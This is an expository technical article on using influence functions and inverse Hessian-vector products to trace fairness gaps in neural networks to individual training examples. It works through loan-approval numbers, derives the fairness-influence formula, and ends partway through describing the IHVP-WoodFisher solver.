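# Influence functions and inverse Hessian-vector products for correcting group disparities in neural networks

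## Background: group disparities, training loss and curvature

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of the data points it was fitted to had slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the late 1960s and 1970s to find out how much a single bad measurement could shift an average or a regression line. Researchers have since applied it to fairness, to estimate which training examples widen or narrow the gap when a neural network treats two groups of people differently. These estimates can guide a repair, either by editing the model or by changing its training data and retraining it.

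Two things go into the estimate: a number for the gap between the groups, and the curvature of the loss that training minimises.

### Measuring the gap between two groups

Take a model that decides whether to grant loans. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would default, Ŷ = 1 if the model approves the loan, and S = 0 or 1 for the applicant's group. A group disparity, M, is a number that measures how differently the model treats the two groups. Four are in common use:

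- **Demographic parity difference:** |P(Ŷ=1 | S=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | S=0)|, the gap in approval rates.
- **Equal opportunity difference:** |P(Ŷ=1 | S=1, Y=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | S=0, Y=1)|, the gap in true positive rates, meaning approval rates among people who would repay.
- **Equalised odds difference:** the equal opportunity difference combined with |P(Ŷ=1 | S=1, Y=0) − P(Ŷ=1 | S=0, Y=0)|, the gap in false positive rates, meaning approval rates among people who would default.
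- **Accuracy difference:** |P(Ŷ=Y | S=1) − P(Ŷ=Y | S=0)|, the gap in how often the model is right.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as conditions for a model to meet; the differences above measure how far a model falls short. Papers combine the two gaps in different ways. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) adds them, while *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) averages them, so the same model gets twice the score under the first convention.

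Suppose the model has ruled on 100 applicants from each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 28 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 6 |
| Would default, refused | 32 | 54 |

The model approves 56 people in group A and 34 in group B, so the demographic parity difference is 0.56 − 0.34 = 0.22. Among those who would repay, it approves 48 of 60 in group A and 28 of 40 in group B, so the equal opportunity difference is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. The accuracy difference is only 0.02 and favors group B, where the model is right about 82 people, compared with 80 in group A.

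Hardt and colleagues make two arguments against demographic parity. It permits a lender to pick qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match, and this can happen without ill intent when the training data contain few examples of a group. It can also rule out a perfect model. In the table, a model that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Its demographic parity difference would be 0.20, hardly better than before, though its equal opportunity difference would be zero.

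A disparity can also vanish without the model improving. A model that refuses every applicant has an approval rate and a true positive rate of zero in both groups. Hardt and colleagues note that any such constant predictor trivially satisfies equalised odds. On these 200 applicants, the model that refuses everyone would be right half the time, compared with 81% for the original model, and the accuracy difference between the groups would rise from 0.02 to 0.20. A fall in a disparity therefore means little unless we also know how accuracy changed.

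### Training as the minimising of an average loss

A neural network computes its predictions from a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For each training example there is a loss, which is small when the prediction is good and large when it is bad. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer: about 0.11 if that probability is 90%, and 2.30 if it is 10%. Training looks for the θ that makes the average over all n examples as small as possible:

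L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(z_i, θ)

Here z_i is the i-th example and ℓ is its loss. The formula does not include group membership. A group with 5% of the examples contributes 5% of the terms, so a model can reach a low average loss while doing badly on that group.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so training moves θ in small steps the opposite way. At a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The gradient on any single example, the training gradient g_i, is usually not zero there, but the g_i add up to zero. If an example with a nonzero gradient is removed, the remaining gradients no longer add up to zero, so the minimum shifts.

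### Steep and flat directions

How far it shifts depends on the curvature. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the slope along parameter j changes as parameter k changes. The loss can be pictured as a long, narrow valley, where the ground rises steeply on both sides but hardly at all along the floor.

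Suppose a model has two parameters that do nearly the same job, so the loss depends strongly on their sum and barely on their difference, and the Hessian has rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). Multiplying the Hessian by the vector (1, 1) gives (10, 10), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1). Each result is the original vector multiplied by a number. Such vectors are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and the numbers, here 10 and 0.1, are its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction.

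Adding a gradient of length 0.1 tilts the surface and moves its minimum. If the gradient lies along the steep direction, where the curvature is 10, the minimum moves by 0.1/10 = 0.01. If it lies along the flat direction, where the curvature is 0.1, the minimum moves by 0.1/0.1 = 1, a hundred times as far. Multiplying a vector by the inverse Hessian divides its component along each eigenvector by the curvature in that direction, which is why the inverse Hessian appears in influence formulas. Koh and Liang (2017) explain in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* that an example has more influence when its gradient points in a direction of little variation, because moving the parameters that way adds little to the loss on the remaining examples.

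All this assumes that θ is at a strict minimum with curvature in every direction, where all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive and its inverse exists. A zero eigenvalue means that the loss surface has no curvature in that direction, and a negative one means that the surface curves downwards, so θ is not at a minimum. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that people commonly stop training networks early, on a loss surface with many dips and ridges, where the Hessian often has zero or negative eigenvalues.

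Real networks are also far flatter than the toy example. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) reported the eigenvalues of small classifiers with two hidden layers of 30 units. A few were much larger than the rest, and their number matched the number of classes in the data. In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) studied a larger network, with 410,880 parameters, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. After they rescaled the inputs so that 100 directions in the data dominated, only about 900 directions in parameter space, roughly one in 450, had high curvature.

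Their explanation is that a change in one layer of a network can offset a change in the next. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling all the weights that lead into such a unit and halving all the weights that lead out leaves the network's output, and therefore its loss, unchanged. A purely linear network allows many more such offsets. ReLUs make most of these slightly inexact, which leaves many eigenvalues small but not zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) also traces the pattern to broken symmetry, and extends the argument to convolutional networks and transformers, the designs behind most image and language models.

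The exact trades do little harm to an influence estimate in principle. They don't change the output, so no example's gradient has any component along them for the inverse to magnify. Nearly flat directions cause the trouble, because dividing a tiny gradient component by a tiny eigenvalue can produce a huge predicted shift. The usual remedy is damping, which means adding a positive number to every diagonal entry of the matrix before inverting it.

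The Hessian's size is a separate obstacle. The Hessian of Kühn and Rosenow's modest network has about 169 billion entries, and they computed only its leading 5,000 eigenvectors. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues in language models of up to 100 billion parameters without forming the full matrix. They used only products of the Hessian and a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as two gradients.

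### Why trace a disparity to training examples

One can reduce a disparity without knowing its cause. Hardt and colleagues do this after training, by setting different approval thresholds for the two groups. Their method leaves the model unchanged and requires knowing each applicant's group when making the decision. Hiding group membership from the model does not work well, because other features often reveal it.

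These measures don't help find the cause of a disparity because they depend only on the joint statistics of outcomes, decisions and groups. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and show that quite different situations can produce identical statistics. The data is worth examining because, according to *IFFair* (2025), bias often originates there. A group may have few examples, wrong labels, or examples unlike the people the model will be used on.

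An experiment by Koh and Liang shows what such a search can find. They trained a simple model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had been, and the new model misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. They then picked one misclassified child and computed the influence of every training example on that error. The 4 children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. This was an easy case, because the fault was planted and the model was far simpler than a deep network.

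The direct way to get such scores is leave-one-out retraining, which removes one example, trains the model again and measures how the disparity changes. This takes n training runs for n examples. With 50,000 examples and a model that trains in an hour, it would take 50,000 hours, or nearly six years on one machine. Koh and Liang used a neural network with only 2,616 parameters and a tenth of a standard set of handwritten digits to check their estimates, because repeated retraining required so much computation.

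An influence function replaces retraining with two calculations. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the first as modelling how a change in an example's weight shifts the parameters, and the second as modelling how the shifted parameters change a quantity of interest. This quantity can be chosen freely, and a group disparity is one option.

### From robust statistics to neural networks

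The idea behind influence functions predates its use on deep networks by about half a century. The statistician Frank Hampel wanted estimates that a few gross errors could not ruin. He thought such errors were common, and in *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) judged that 5 to 10% of the values in a data set are usually wrong. One of his illustrations was a famous set of ten figures comparing two sleeping drugs. Nine of them lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. Removing the tenth lowers the mean from 1.58 to 1.24. Hampel studied such effects with the influence curve, which he had defined in 1968. It gives the change in an estimate per unit of added weight, as the weight added at a chosen value approaches zero. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) treated it as essentially the first derivative of the estimate.

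At Bell Laboratories, Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, reached much the same result by a different route. The ordinary jackknife leaves out each observation in turn and recomputes the estimate. Jaeckel instead reduced an observation's weight slightly and let the reduction shrink towards zero, which gives the derivative of the estimate with respect to that weight. For a mean, this derivative is the observation minus the mean. For the outlier in the sleep figures, it is 4.6 − 1.58 = 3.02. Each of the ten observations carries a tenth of the weight, so dropping the outlier should lower the mean by about 0.30. The actual fall is 0.34. Jaeckel also worked out the derivative for any one-parameter estimate that solves an equation summed over the data. Up to sign, it is the observation's own term divided by the average slope of all the terms. For a training loss, that is the observation's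 gradient divided by the curvature.

Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, brought influence functions into everyday data analysis. They warned that a few cases can dominate a least squares fit and showed how to find those cases, using data from cloud-seeding trials in Florida. Problems of that era were small. According to Koh and Liang, this one had 24 observations and 10 parameters.

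Machine learning made little use of influence functions for decades. Koh and Liang attributed this to the computation that second derivatives require and to the assumption that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. In their 2017 paper, they reduced the computation by using Hessian-vector products and tested the estimates on convolutional networks, where the assumption fails. They mostly studied how a training example affects the loss on a single test example. In 2022, Sattigeri and colleagues, and separately Wang and colleagues, used the same methods to study how a training example affects the gap between two groups.

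## The influence of one training example on a group disparity

The influence of a training example on a group disparity is the rate at which the disparity changes as we slightly increase the example's weight in training.

### Deriving the formula

Give example i an extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z_i, θ) instead of L(θ). The minimum now depends on ε, so call it θ(ε). At ε = 0 it is the trained model. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

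∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z_i, θ(ε)) = 0

This stays true as ε changes, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε must also be zero. By the product and chain rules,

[∇²L + ε ∇²ℓ(z_i)] · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z_i) = 0

At ε = 0, the bracket is just the Hessian H, and the last term is the training gradient g_i. That leaves H · dθ/dε = −g_i, or

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_i

The minus sign is there because extra weight on an example pulls the parameters downhill on that example's loss.

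A disparity M depends on ε only through the parameters. Write m for the disparity gradient, the gradient of M with respect to the parameters at the trained model. The chain rule then gives the fairness influence of example i:

I_i = dM/dε = −mᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Koh and Liang derived the parameter change this way. Sattigeri and colleagues extended the derivation to group disparities, and so did Yao and Liu (2023) in *On the Cause of Unfairness*.

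The derivation requires a twice-differentiable loss, a differentiable disparity, parameters at a minimum, and an invertible Hessian. Koh and Liang also assume that the loss is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. Sattigeri and colleagues require only a local minimum, since a tiny ε moves it only slightly. The formula then describes how that minimum moves, but a network retrained from scratch may reach a different one.

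Koh and Liang also analyzed the case where training stops slightly short of the minimum. They considered a Newton step, which moves the parameters to the minimum of a quadratic fitted to the loss. In this case the step has an extra term, but that term is the same whichever example gains weight, so it doesn't change the examples' ranking.

### From extra weight to removal

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n. The disparity then changes by about −I_i/n, which narrows the gap if I_i is positive.

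*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* describes removal as a finite step along the path that the minimum traces as ε changes. The influence function approximates that path with a straight line. With the loss ½(x_i − θ)², the fitted parameter is the mean and the Hessian is 1. For Hampel's sleep figures, the influence function predicted that the mean would fall by 0.302, but it fell by 0.336. The prediction was too small because it set ε to zero in the curvature term, which kept the curvature at 1. Removing one of the ten observations also removes its share of the curvature, leaving 0.9, and 0.302/0.9 gives the actual fall of 0.336. With 1,000 observations, the remaining curvature would be 0.999 and the error would be a tenth of a percent.

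Published scores differ in sign and scale, so anyone comparing them has to check their conventions first. Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, drop the minus sign and define the Hessian as a sum over the examples instead of an average. Their score equals −I_i/n, the predicted effect of removal, so a negative score marks an example whose removal narrows the gap. Yao and Liu subtract the disparity after a change from the disparity before it, so for a removal their score has the same sign as I_i. Sattigeri and colleagues also use this sign, but they omit a factor of 1/n when they differentiate with respect to an example's weight. This doesn't change the ranking, but it makes each predicted effect n times too large. They later tune the scale of their correction on validation data, which can compensate for the error.

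The same reasoning applies to changing an example instead of removing it. Moving a weight of 1/n from the original record to an altered copy changes the disparity by about (1/n) × (the copy's influence minus the original's). Koh and Liang point out that the alteration can be large, such as a flipped label, because the weight moved is still small. Yao and Liu use this to estimate how the disparity would change if a training example had a different label, different features or a different group. Changing a label is easy, but to change someone's group, they train a second network to estimate how the person's other features would differ, then use the original model to assign the label.

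### Smooth stand-ins for a disparity

The group disparities that people report, such as differences in approval rates, have no useful gradient. If the model approves everyone with a probability above 0.5, an applicant whose probability falls from 0.510 to 0.509 is still approved, so the approval rate doesn't change. In a group of 100 applicants, the rate stays the same under most small changes to the parameters and jumps by 0.01 when one applicant crosses the threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and every training example would have an influence of zero.

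The usual remedy is a smooth surrogate, a differentiable stand-in that counts probabilities instead of decisions. For demographic parity, Sattigeri and colleagues take the mean predicted probability in each group:

M = |mean of p(x) over S=1 − mean of p(x) over S=0|

Restricting both means to people with Y = 1 gives a surrogate for equal opportunity. The applicant whose score falls from 0.510 to 0.509 now lowers the group's mean by 0.00001. The surrogate can shrink without any decision changing, so it is an imperfect guide to the real gap.

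Other surrogates weigh people differently. Yao and Liu average the logit, the logarithm of the odds, instead of the probability. An increase in probability from 99% to 99.9% raises the logit from 4.6 to 6.9, so a few very confident predictions can dominate the average. Li and Liu use the training loss as their surrogate for equal opportunity, comparing its mean among the people in each group who would repay. For those people, the loss falls as the predicted probability of repaying rises.

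The absolute value is not differentiable at zero. Sattigeri and colleagues dismiss this because the gap is rarely exactly zero, which is fair for the gradient. But the linear estimate can still overshoot when the gap is near zero. If the gap is 0.0005 and the formula predicts a change of −0.0008, the result is a gap of 0.0003 in favour of the other group.

In *FairIF*, Wang and colleagues chose a more elaborate surrogate for true positive and true negative rates. It relies on the Gumbel-softmax, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) introduced as a smooth version of drawing a category at random. *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets out the steps. For each category j, take the logarithm of its probability π_j and add random noise −log(−log u_j), where u_j is a random number between 0 and 1. Picking the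 category with the highest total is the same as drawing a category with the probabilities π. The smooth version replaces that hard choice with a softmax, which turns the totals into positive shares that add up to one:

softmax((log π + noise) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the shares are to 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying, and the noise adds 0.5 to the log-probability for "approve" and 0.2 to the one for "refuse", giving totals of 0.14 and −1.00. The share for approval is then 0.76 at τ = 1 and above 0.9999 at τ = 0.1. Averaging the approval shares over everyone in a group who would repay gives a differentiable version of that group's true positive rate.

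This may not improve on the plain mean. At low temperatures, the share averaged over the noise approaches the probability, so the applicant counts for about 0.7 either way, even though a model with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would always approve them. Lowering the temperature also brings the jumps back, so most draws have almost no gradient and a few have a very large one.

Wang and colleagues argue that equalising both rates also closes the accuracy gap, but this holds only if the groups have equal shares of people who would repay, or if the true positive rate equals the true negative rate. Suppose that, in both groups of the earlier loan example, a model approved 80% of those who would repay and refused 90% of those who would default. It would classify 84 people correctly in group A and 86 in group B.

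### Where group labels are needed

Only m involves the groups. The other two ingredients in the formula, the training gradients and the Hessian, come from the ordinary loss, which uses only features and outcomes. If the disparity is measured on a separate validation set, the training examples don't need group labels, and a record can have a high fairness influence even if its group is unknown.

Wang and colleagues note that privacy rules and legal limits often make group labels hard to collect, so *FairIF* requires them only on a small validation set. Sattigeri and colleagues also measure the disparity on held-out data, because this gave better results than measuring it on the training set.

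### One solve for every example

Evaluating the formula from right to left means computing H⁻¹g_i for each example and then multiplying by m. Each H⁻¹g_i is an inverse Hessian-vector product, which requires solving a large system of equations, so n examples require n solves.

There is no need for this. The Hessian is symmetric, because the order in which one takes two derivatives makes no difference, and its inverse is symmetric too. So mᵀH⁻¹g_i equals (H⁻¹m)ᵀg_i. The vector s = H⁻¹m doesn't depend on i, so one can compute it once and then score every example with a dot product:

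I_i = −s · g_i

If one inverse Hessian-vector product takes ten minutes to compute, computing one for each of 50,000 training examples would take almost a year. It is faster to compute a single product, using the gradient of the disparity, and then one gradient and one dot product for each example. Koh and Liang did this for test losses, and Sattigeri and colleagues do it for disparities. A second disparity requires one more inverse Hessian-vector product, but the same pass over the training gradients can be used for both.

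Li and Liu's published algorithm uses the naive order. This makes little difference for a small model, since one can invert H once and reuse the inverse. The stored vectors H⁻¹g_i can then also score any new disparity without another solve. But for a network with 400,000 parameters and 50,000 examples, those vectors would contain 20 billion numbers.

### A worked example with two parameters

Take a model with two parameters, one along a steep direction of the loss and the other along a flat one:

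| | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature (H) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Disparity gradient (m) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Training gradient (g) | 2 | −0.5 |
| H⁻¹m | 0.1 | 2 |
| Contribution to influence | −0.2 | +1.0 |

Solving for s gives (0.1, 2). Its dot product with g is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the fairness influence is +0.8. Removing this example from a training set of 1,000 should narrow the gap by about 0.0008, for instance from 0.1000 to 0.0992.

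The flat direction determines the sign, although both gradients are smaller there, because dividing by the curvature shrinks the steep direction's contribution tenfold and magnifies the flat direction's tenfold. Without the inverse Hessian, the score would be −(1 × 2 + 0.2 × (−0.5)) = −1.9, which would wrongly imply that removing the example widens the gap. If the flat curvature were above 0.5 instead of 0.1, the influence would be negative. An error in estimating a small eigenvalue can therefore change the sign of the computed influence.

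Koh and Liang saw a similar failure in a simple model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image looked helpful, and every image with the other label looked harmful. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of any two images is at least zero. When they included the inverse Hessian, many images with the same label as the test image were harmful.

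### Other scores with similar names

Replacing m with the gradient of the average validation loss gives an example's influence on loss. Li and Liu compute this alongside fairness influence, and *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) also treats the two separately. Removing a training example can easily improve one measure and worsen the other. Suppose the gradient of the validation loss in the two-parameter example is (0.5, −0.1). The influence on loss is then −(0.1 + 0.5) = −0.6, so removing the training example would narrow the gap by 0.0008 but raise the loss by 0.0006.

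Li and Liu prove that some combination of reduced weights on training examples lowers the estimated disparity without raising the estimated loss. Their main conditions are that the gradients of the two quantities don't lie along the same line and that the training gradients span parameter space. The second condition requires at least as many training examples as parameters, and large networks are often trained on far fewer.

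*IFFair* scores an example by its influence on each group's total loss, which takes one solve per group, and then subtracts one group's score from the other's. The difference is not the influence on a disparity, because totals grow with the size of the group. Suppose removing an example raises the loss by 0.001 for each of 900 people in the privileged group and by 0.002 for each of 100 people in the unprivileged group. The totals rise by 0.9 and 0.2. Because the privileged group's total rises more, one of the method's two variants would treat the example as biased and a candidate for less weight, even though removing it raises the loss twice as much for each member of the unprivileged group. A group's loss can also fall without more approvals, if the model refuses its likely defaulters with more confidence.

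A different question is how a fairness constraint acts through each training example. Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, study models trained to minimise the average loss plus a penalty on the disparity. They assume that the penalty is an average of separate terms, one for each example. An example then affects the model both through its loss and through its term in the penalty. To estimate the effect of removing example i, they undo one small step of training. The output for person j changes by approximately

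(step size / n) × K(i, j) × (slope of i's loss + c × slope of i's penalty term)

Here c is the strength of the penalty. K(i, j), the neural tangent kernel, is the dot product of the output's gradients on examples i and j. It measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on the other. The part containing c is the influence of the constraint, which is zero without a penalty, whereas fairness influence exists for any trained model.

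The method doesn't use an inverse Hessian, so it takes less computation but ignores how the loss's curvature differs between directions. It also needs the group of every training example. For demographic parity, the slope of the penalty term is +1 for members of the group with the higher outputs and −1 for everyone else. The outcome label doesn't affect this slope, so a mislabelled record gets the same constraint score as a correctly labelled copy. The two records' fairness influences would differ, because g_i depends on the label.

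Wang, Wang and Liu also show that the penalties for demographic parity and equalised odds give identical scores when one group has both the higher true positive rate and the higher false positive rate. This happens because their relaxed version of each gap adds up the model's outputs for each group without dividing by the group's size. Group A in the loan example has both higher rates, so the scores would not distinguish the two criteria there, even though a perfect model would satisfy equalised odds and violate demographic parity.

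They tested the scores on the Adult data set, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. They removed the examples whose constraint scores were closest to zero and retrained a small network with the demographic parity penalty. This is nearly the reverse of removing the examples with the highest fairness influence. When less than 40% of the data remained, the disparity was much lower than after removing examples at random or by their influence on loss. The best trade-off with accuracy came when 20 to 40% of the data remained, and below 10% the disparity was high again. Because they removed examples in bulk and kept the penalty in place, the experiment does not show whether a single example's score predicts the effect of removing it.

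## Computing the inverse Hessian-vector product

Scoring every training example against a disparity requires a single inverse Hessian-vector product, s = H⁻¹m, which is hard to compute because H is so large. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 10¹⁴ entries and would fill nearly 500 terabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting the Hessian directly takes around np² + p³ operations, for n examples and p parameters. For ResNet-18, p³ alone is 1.3 × 10²¹, which would take about five months on a processor doing 10¹⁴ operations a second.

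*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) distinguishes two ways to avoid inverting the full Hessian. Iterative solvers only multiply it by vectors, while parametric methods replace it with a matrix simple enough to invert.

### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. To compute it, take the gradient of the loss, form its dot product with v, and differentiate the result again:

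Hv = ∇(∇L · v)

The loss L = 5θ₁² + 0.05θ₂² has curvatures 10 and 0.1. Its gradient is (10θ₁, 0.1θ₂), and the dot product of the gradient with v = (1, 0.2) is 10θ₁ + 0.02θ₂. Differentiating that gives (10, 0.02), which is Hv. The dot product is a single number, so the second differentiation takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues note in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* that the standard theory of automatic differentiation predicts computation of the same order as a gradient, although people often think these products take too much computation to be practical.

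One can also avoid the second differentiation by computing the gradient at θ + δv and at θ − δv, for a small δ, and dividing the difference by 2δ.

### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

A trained network's Hessian often has negative eigenvalues, which several solvers cannot handle. The usual substitute is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G. A network's parameters affect the loss only through its outputs, the scores it turns into probabilities. By the chain rule, the Hessian is therefore a sum of two terms, one from the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs and one from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps only the first:

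G = (1/n) Σ JᵢᵀBᵢJᵢ

Here Jᵢ is the Jacobian of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Bᵢ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. For any vector u, uᵀGu is the average of (Jᵢu)ᵀBᵢ(Jᵢu). If the loss is convex in the outputs, as cross-entropy is, none of these terms can be negative, so G has no negative eigenvalues. It can still have zero eigenvalues, so solvers add damping to make it invertible.

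For cross-entropy, B = diag(q) − qqᵀ, where q is the vector of predicted probabilities. With two classes at 70% and 30%, the entries of B are ±0.21. At 99% and 1%, they shrink to about ±0.01, so confident predictions contribute little curvature. The discarded term is proportional to the gap between the predicted probabilities and the true label, so it is small where the model fits well and can be large on examples the model gets wrong, including mislabelled ones.

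Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, multiply G by a vector u using three forward passes and one backward pass. Two of the forward passes, at θ + 0.01u and θ − 0.01u, measure how the outputs change along u. The third, at θ, gives the probabilities used in B. They multiply the change in the outputs by B to get a weight for each output, then run a backward pass through the weighted sum of outputs to get Gu. This lets their code run an iterative solver on language models with 7 billion parameters using four A100 GPUs.

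### Conjugate gradients

The method of conjugate gradients turns the inversion into a minimisation. The expression ½tᵀHt − vᵀt has gradient Ht − v, so it is lowest where t = H⁻¹v. The solver starts with t = 0 and r = d = v, then repeats these steps:

1. α = rᵀr / dᵀHd
2. t ← t + αd
3. r′ = r − αHd
4. d ← r′ + (r′ᵀr′ / rᵀr) d, and r ← r′

Step 1 finds the distance to the lowest point along the search direction d. Step 4 sets the next direction so that moving along it does not undo earlier progress.

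In the earlier two-parameter example, the curvatures were 10 and 0.1, the disparity gradient was (1, 0.2), and the correct s was (0.1, 2). The solver's first step gives (0.104, 0.021), and its second gives the exact answer. Stopping after one step would give a fairness influence of −0.20 for the training example instead of +0.80.

Conjugate gradient can take p steps to reach an exact answer, though Koh and Liang note that far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step makes a full pass over the training data, because the search directions stay conjugate only if the matrix doesn't change between steps. The method needs little memory, about four vectors of length p. It also assumes positive curvature in every direction. If dᵀHd is negative, the quadratic has no lowest point along d, and the solver steps to the highest point instead.

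### LiSSA

LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, replaces the full pass with a small random batch. It relies on a series for division. For any h between 0 and 1,

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

With h = 0.5, the series 1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2. The matrix version is the Neumann series, H⁻¹v = v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …. A solver can add one term at a time by starting with r₀ = v and repeating rⱼ = v + (I − H)rⱼ₋₁.

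Hessians of real networks have eigenvalues far above 1, so practical versions multiply the matrix by a scaling factor η. They also add damping λ and estimate the Hessian from a batch, written H̃:

rⱼ = v + (I − η(H̃ + λI)) rⱼ₋₁

This settles around (H + λI)⁻¹v divided by η, so the last step is to multiply by η. Omitting that step makes every score 1/η times too large but leaves the ranking unchanged.

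Stopping the iteration early causes error mainly in the flat directions. In the two-parameter example with η = 0.1, no damping and the full Hessian, the estimate is correct in the steep direction from the start, but its error in the flat direction shrinks by only 1% a step. The estimated fairness influence has the wrong sign for the first 21 steps. It reaches 0.44 after 100 steps and 0.79 after 500, while the true value is 0.80.

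Koh and Liang used a single random example for each step. Because the draws are independent, the result is right on average, and averaging several runs reduces the noise. They tested this on a simple classifier trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. Their 10 runs of 5,000 steps took 50,000 single-example products, fewer than conjugate gradients need for one step. Even a single run picked out the most influential examples, though its scores were noisier. T steps with batches of b examples take about Tbp operations and require storing only a few vectors.

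Klochkov and Liu show that, apart from the factor η, LiSSA is the same as stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic that conjugate gradients minimise:

u ← u − η[(H̃ + λI)u − v]

Here η is a learning rate, so LiSSA can diverge if η is too large or the batches are too small.

*HyperINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) averaged N random matrices of the form ssᵀ, added damping, and used several solvers to multiply the inverse of the resulting matrix by a random vector. LiSSA converged only in limited circumstances, such as when N was large. However, the LiSSA update the paper describes has no scaling factor, so it diverges whenever an eigenvalue of the matrix exceeds 2. With random vectors like those in the paper, that happens unless N is at least about six times the dimension, which may explain the result.

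Zhou and colleagues' own solver inverts a matrix A with Schulz's iteration, X ← X(2I − AX). The iteration squares the error at every step and took fewer than 20 steps, but each step multiplies whole matrices. They make this practical for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only thin d-by-r matrices added to the network. They reduce the curvature of each thin matrix to a d-by-d matrix by assuming that the r columns of its gradient are independent and identically distributed with a mean of zero.

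### Building the inverse from training gradients

Another approach avoids second derivatives by using the training gradients to estimate the curvature. The empirical Fisher matrix is the average of their outer products:

F = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this average would equal the Gauss-Newton Hessian in expectation if the labels were sampled from the model's predicted probabilities instead of taken from the data. *M-FAC* (2021) notes that this version of the Fisher matrix also equals the Hessian when the model's predicted distribution matches that of the data. Sattigeri and colleagues acknowledge that the empirical version lacks the same guarantee but say it works well in practice.

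Each outer product changes the inverse in a simple way, given by the Woodbury identity. *WoodFisher* (2020), written for compressing networks, starts with F₀⁻¹ = I/λ and adds one gradient at a time. Writing g for the next gradient, gⱼ₊₁, the update is

Fⱼ₊₁⁻¹ = Fⱼ⁻¹ − (Fⱼ⁻¹g gᵀFⱼ⁻¹) / (n + gᵀFⱼ⁻¹g)

One pass gives the exact inverse of F + λI, but storing that inverse takes p² numbers. *M-FAC* avoids storing the matrix by working from a fixed set of k gradients. After a preparation step of about k²p operations, each product with the inverse takes about kp operations and is exact for the Fisher matrix of those gradients.

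DataInf, which Zhou and colleagues use as a comparison, adds damping to each example's outer product, inverts the results separately, and averages the inverses. This is fast, but it only approximates the inverse of the average. For curvatures of 1 and 3, averaging the inverses gives 0.67, whereas inverting the average gives 0.50.

### IHVP-WoodFisher

Sattigeri and colleagues wanted the WoodFisher recursion without its p² storage. Their version, IHVP-WoodFisher, tracks two vectors:

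oⱼ₊₁ = oⱼ − oⱼ (gⱼ₊₁ᵀoⱼ) / (n + gⱼ₊₁ᵀoⱼ)

kⱼ₊₁ = kⱼ − oⱼ (gⱼ₊₁ᵀkⱼ) / (n + gⱼ₊₁ᵀoⱼ)

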